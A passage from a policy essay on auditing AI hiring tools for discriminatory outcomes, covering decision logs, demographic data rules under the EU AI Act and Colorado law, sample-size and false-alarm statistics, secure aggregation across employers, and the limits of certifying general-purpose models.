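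| 6. Find the cause | Checks its own criteria and its recruiters | Reruns the model on altered files |
| 7. Justify or change | Shows that the job needs the criterion, or drops it | Offers alternatives and repairs the model |
| 8. Repeat | Measures again after each update | Announces updates in advance |

As in the Workday case, the employer knows the job and the outcomes, while the vendor can compare results across many employers. If the vendor built its product on another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer often receives only prompts. Some business customers negotiate no-retention terms, under which the developer doesn't keep the prompts.

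Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even with full cooperation. No party can do this alone, but an employer and a vendor can measure the system together if they share records. They currently have little obligation to do so.

### Listing the tools and logging the decisions

Legal definitions are a poor guide to which tools belong on the list. From January 1, 2027, California's privacy rules will cover tools that substantially replace human decision-making at larger businesses. Colorado's new law will cover any tool whose output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter analyses each recommendation properly and has authority to change it, the tool falls outside California's rules but not Colorado's.

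Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* also excludes search, advertising and spreadsheets that people analyse by hand. It exempts a general chatbot if nobody intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. An employer looking for disparities should list any of these tools that affect who gets considered. It should also ask recruiters whether they paste résumés into a chatbot, because purchasing records wouldn't show it.

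For each applicant, the log should contain the file and prompt exactly as the model received them, the model version, the settings and the recommendation. It should also record whether a recruiter opened the file, any override and the final decision. The prompt matters because an employer may have written a criterion there, such as the employment-gap rule. The version is needed to tell whether an update caused a disparity, and the record of opened files to tell whether the model's rejection was final.

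The AI Act will require part of this. High-risk systems must allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*), and the same minimum applies to developers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Six months is too short to compare a model's recommendations with a year of job performance. A log of the system's own events also doesn't necessarily include what a recruiter decided afterwards.

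Colorado has a longer retention period of three years, but the records only have to show compliance with a law that doesn't require anyone to measure disparities. An employer could comply without recording which groups applicants belong to.

If the developer keeps nothing, the employer's log may be the only full record. No-retention terms protect applicants' privacy, so requiring the employer to keep a log makes more sense than banning those terms.

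### Group data and the comparison pool

The simplest way to learn applicants' demographic groups is to ask them on a voluntary form. The employer can store the answers under random identifiers in a file that neither the model nor the recruiters can open. Some people will decline, and estimating their race from names and addresses introduces errors, so the employer should report how many answers are missing.

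European law has restricted this kind of data more tightly. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, whose text the Council of the EU has published, lets developers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that no other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would work. They must replace names with codes, restrict and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The amendment has been in force since July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

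Another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, so an employer can't send applicants' ethnicity to its vendor. A strict reading could also exclude an outside auditor. The vendor can instead send its scores to the employer, which joins them with the group data and returns only totals.

Under the deletion rule, an employer has to delete applicants' ethnicity data after fixing a model, so it can't use the same applicants to check whether the bias returns with the next update. It could keep the totals for each group, but it would need new group data to test a new version.

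Before looking at results, the employer should define the comparison pool, meaning the people whose selection rates it will compare. For a job that requires a licence, the pool is the applicants who have one. Choosing the pool afterwards would let the employer pick the definition that gave the best ratio.

The employer should calculate rates at each stage as well as for the whole process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes how a hiring tool behaves from what the wider process produces. A model could advance both groups equally while recruiters then choose mostly from group A. It could also create a disparity that recruiters later even out, but under *Teal* that later correction is not a defence.

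### How many applicants it takes

Suppose the true selection rates are 40% and 32%, which gives an adverse impact ratio of exactly 0.8. An employer that tests at the 5% level accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are really equal. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

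*n* = (1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)))² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives

(1.96 × 0.679 + 0.842 × 0.676)² / 0.08² ≈ 564.

A slightly simpler formula in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives about 561. The number changes greatly with the size of the difference and the selection rates.

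| True selection rates | Adverse impact ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 25% | 0.625 | 152 |
| 40% and 32% | 0.80 | 564 |
| 40% and 36% | 0.90 | 2,311 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | 6,745 |

Halving the difference between two groups' selection rates roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed to detect it. This number is highest for competitive jobs because their selection rates are low, so the same ratio between the groups' rates corresponds to a much smaller difference.

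Disparities are harder to detect when groups differ in size. By the formula from Singh and colleagues, if group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, an employer needs about 3,000 applicants to detect a difference between 40% and 32%, compared with about 1,120 if the groups are equal. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports a similar problem with ABROCA, which compares how well a model distinguishes good from bad outcomes in each group. When the groups or outcomes were unbalanced, statistical power stayed low even with 2,000 records.

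An employer with 50 applicants, 30 from group A and 20 from group B, has less than a 10% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 40% and 32%, so it learns almost nothing from finding no significant disparity.

A vendor can combine results from small employers to detect disparities that are hard to detect at any one of them. Suppose 20 employers each have 30 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, and each advances 12 from group A and 5 from group B. At equal rates, 6.8 of those 17 places would go to group B, so each employer has a shortfall of 1.8 people. That is 1.1 standard errors at one employer, but the combined shortfall of 36 people is 4.9 standard errors. Comparing applicants within each employer before combining the results avoids the false disparities that can come from adding raw totals.

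### Combining results without sharing group data

Employers can use a cryptographic technique called secure aggregation to let a vendor calculate that total without revealing their own shortfalls. Suppose three employers have shortfalls of 1.8, 0.4 and 2.3. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one employer adds to its figure and the other subtracts.

| | True shortfall | Secret numbers | Figure the vendor receives |
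|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 1.8 | + 50 + 20 | 71.8 |
| Second employer | 0.4 | − 50 + 70 | 20.4 |
| Third employer | 2.3 | − 20 − 70 | −87.7 |
| Total | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the vendor learns the correct total but nothing about any one employer. A real system would draw the numbers at random from a very large range and use the same method to add up the variances needed for the standard error. European regulators would still have to confirm that sending such a figure doesn't count as giving others access to sensitive data.

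This method hides which employer has the problem, so each employer must still examine its own results. Published tables need separate protection. If a table shows that the only Native American applicant for a job failed, everyone who knows that person learns the result. Adding small random errors to the counts can prevent this, but it distorts the rates most for the smallest groups, which are also the hardest to protect. An error of three people changes the rate by less than one percentage point in a group of 400, but by 30 points in a group of ten.

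### False alarms

An employer that tests enough groups and jobs will find a disparity by chance. Suppose it makes six group comparisons for each of ten kinds of job, and the true rates are equal in all 60. At the 5% level it should expect three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%.

A common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each comparison must pass a threshold of about 0.08%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, but detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 32% then requires about 1,260 people in each group instead of 564. Singh and colleagues leave open how auditors could test many groups with smaller samples.

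Another option is to see whether the disparity returns in the next hiring round. A false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of reappearing in the same direction. But if the disparity is real, waiting exposes another round of applicants to it. A sensible compromise is to make cheap checks at once, such as looking for errors in the data, and to save expensive studies for disparities that are very large or recur.

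Testing every month creates the same problem. Twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Auditors should therefore report how many comparisons they made, including those that found no significant difference.

### Finding the cause and responding

Once a disparity seems real, the employer and vendor have to find out which part of the process causes it. Testing the parts separately may not be enough if, for example, applicants must pass both a skills match from one vendor and an experience score from another.

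| | Group A (600) | Group B (400) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the skills match | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Pass the experience score | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Pass both | 240 (40%) | 100 (25%) | 0.625 |

Each vendor can truthfully report equal pass rates for the two groups among the 1,000 applicants. But a larger share of group A passes both tests, because people in group A who pass one test tend to pass the other, which happens less often in group B. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's threshold can interact in this way, and recommend testing components both alone and together.

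With complete logs, the vendor can rerun the same files while changing one thing at a time, such as a threshold or the dates that reveal an employment gap. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a tool for this that would run alongside an employer's recruitment software and examine individual decisions. Such a tool can help explain a disparity, but the employer still needs the counts to detect one.

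The employer must then either change the criterion or show that the job requires it. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend checking the model's predictions against the later performance of people in each group. Since employers have performance records only for the people they hired, they could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejected. Even 20 interviews might show that the model overlooks good candidates.

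Contracts should settle in advance who repairs which faults. Sharma and Molamohammadi suggest that contracts distinguish faults in training data from faults in an employer's settings, and specify deadlines and who pays. They also recommend that employers decide beforehand what would make them suspend a tool and how they would screen applicants without it. The AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and then to tell the developer and the authorities.

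Their most demanding recommendation is to reconsider past applicants. If the employer drops the gap rule, it could reopen all 320 files rejected under it, 120 from group A and 200 from group B. If half of them advance, the same share as among other applicants, 60 more people from group A and 100 more from group B get an interview. Both groups' selection rates rise to 50%. Nobody loses an interview and the same rule applies to everyone, which should reduce the risk of a claim like the one in *Ricci*. But the employer has to conduct 160 more interviews.

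Adjusting the outputs directly is quicker. After the federal government sued Meta in 2022 over its housing advertisements, the company agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances who sees the ads. This shows that software can monitor and correct aggregate results. But an employer that rebalanced its interviews by race in the same way would be deciding individual cases by group, which is disparate treatment.

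### Checking each update

A disparity can appear after an employer has tested its system. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least quarterly, and after a vendor's update or a change in thresholds, job requirements or the applicant pool. A wave of layoffs can change who applies and therefore the selection rates, even if the model stays the same.

The best way to test an update is to run the old and new versions on the same files. Suppose the old version advances 100 of group B's 400 applicants. The new one rejects 30 of those 100 and advances 10 others, so the share advancing falls from 25% to 20%. If the changes were equally likely to go either way, a net loss of 20 among 40 changed decisions would be 3.2 standard errors. If the employer instead waited and compared two separate rounds of 400 group B applicants, the same five-point fall would be only 1.7 standard errors.

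This test is possible only if the vendor announces the update in advance and keeps the old version available. Colorado's law makes developers of covered tools notify deployers of material updates "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change.

### Why a developer can't certify a general-purpose model

A developer cannot certify its model as fair before anyone uses it, because the adverse impact ratio depends on the applicants as well as the model. The model that favoured applicants with an internship had a ratio of 0.75 because half of group A but only a quarter of group B had done one. At another employer, where half of each group had done one, the same model would have a ratio of 1.0. A model could guarantee equal selection rates everywhere only if it ignored such differences between files, which would make it useless for choosing staff.

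*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fairness standard has to suit a particular use, and that large language models have too many uses for one standard. A lender may want to exclude information about gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing personal traits from the training data isn't feasible either, because models can infer them from ordinary writing. Combining two models that are each fair may still produce an unfair system.

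Standards of fairness can also conflict, since even a lending model that predicts repayment perfectly approves groups at different rates if they repay at different rates. The developer can't decide for every lender, employer and hospital which standard matters most.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't a mathematical proof and that new methods might get around some of the problems. Their conclusion is also compatible with narrower claims. For example, a developer could certify that swapping names changed decisions by less than one percentage point in a published set of hiring prompts. An employer could use that result as long as it didn't treat the result as evidence about its own applicants.

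Developers could support oversight in several other ways:

- They could publish tests in which the model makes decisions about realistic files, with long prompts as well as short ones.
- They could supply logging tools that attach an exact model version to every response.
- They could announce changes early enough for customers to compare versions.
- They could give auditors deeper access to closed models, including the internal activity that Karvonen and Marks edited in open ones.

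Anthis and colleagues also want companies to share information about how people use their models. Developers can't share prompts they don't keep, so researchers would need to get some of this information from deployers.

Colorado will require developers to describe a tool's intended uses, known limitations and training data, and to explain how deployers should monitor it. These duties generally apply only if the developer markets, configures or contracts the tool for decisions about people. The developer of a general-purpose model may therefore have to tell an employer very little.

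### What regulators need

A regulator needs the power to demand complete logs without waiting for a complaint, because applicants rarely know enough to complain. It also needs staff who can analyse the logs. Colorado's legislature gave its Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year to implement the new law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and record-keeping duties, and the office must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation first.

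Auditors need common standards that specify the comparison pool, the treatment of missing data, the minimum sample and the cut-off the employer actually uses. The standards should rule out random scores, which some auditors in New York have used as test data. Auditors should also be able to rerun the system itself. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that auditors now have limited access to proprietary systems and training data.

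Independent researchers need legal protection when they send matched fictional applications to a hiring system, because a vendor's terms of use may forbid false information. The protection could require them to limit the number of applications, keep personal data secure and tell the vendor what they find before publishing it.

Companies that test themselves also need some protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already gives lenders a limited privilege for certain self-tests if they take steps to correct likely violations. A similar rule for hiring could reduce a company's penalties and keep its test reports out of court if the company corrects the problem by a deadline. The rule shouldn't shield the underlying decisions, or an employer could run a test to hide its selection rates from the people it rejected.

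### Objections

The most common objection from business is cost. Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost companies. The complaint is fair, and it applies even more to the eight steps, which require more than Colorado does.

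The steps differ greatly in cost. Counting decisions is cheap if the software already stores them. A study of whether a criterion predicts performance is expensive, but an employer needs one only if a disparity persists and it wants to keep the criterion. Lawmakers could require small employers only to keep logs and request group data, leaving the statistics to vendors. Crenshaw also asks for staged deadlines. Logging should come first, because nobody can recreate missing records later.

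Privacy is a stronger objection, since applicants may reasonably distrust an employer that asks about their ethnicity or health. Separate storage and secure aggregation reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a dishonest employer could still look at the answers. Applicants should therefore remain free to decline, even though this makes the measurements less accurate.

A fixed ratio also gives employers a reason to manipulate their figures. The employer with rates of 40% and 25% could reach 0.8 by rejecting 53 more people from group A, which helps nobody in group B. It could also attract 168 extra applicants from group A with no chance of success, which would lower that group's rate to 31.25% without changing who gets an interview. Regulators can discourage this by using the ratio only to decide when to investigate, and by also examining the counts and the applicant pool. Using the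 ratio this way also weakens the incentive to adopt quotas.

Lawyers may warn that the records create legal risk. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* illustrates this with Amazon's résumé model, which the company built but, according to the survey, never used. An employer that didn't know its model was biased might claim it had no better alternative, but for one that knew, fixing the model would be an obvious alternative. An employer that measures a disparity and does nothing may therefore be worse off in court than one that never measured it.

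Good records also help an employer that acts on them, because it has to prove business necessity and may need to show that a change had nothing to do with race. But the employers with the largest disparities have the most to fear from measuring them, so they are the least likely to test if testing is voluntary.
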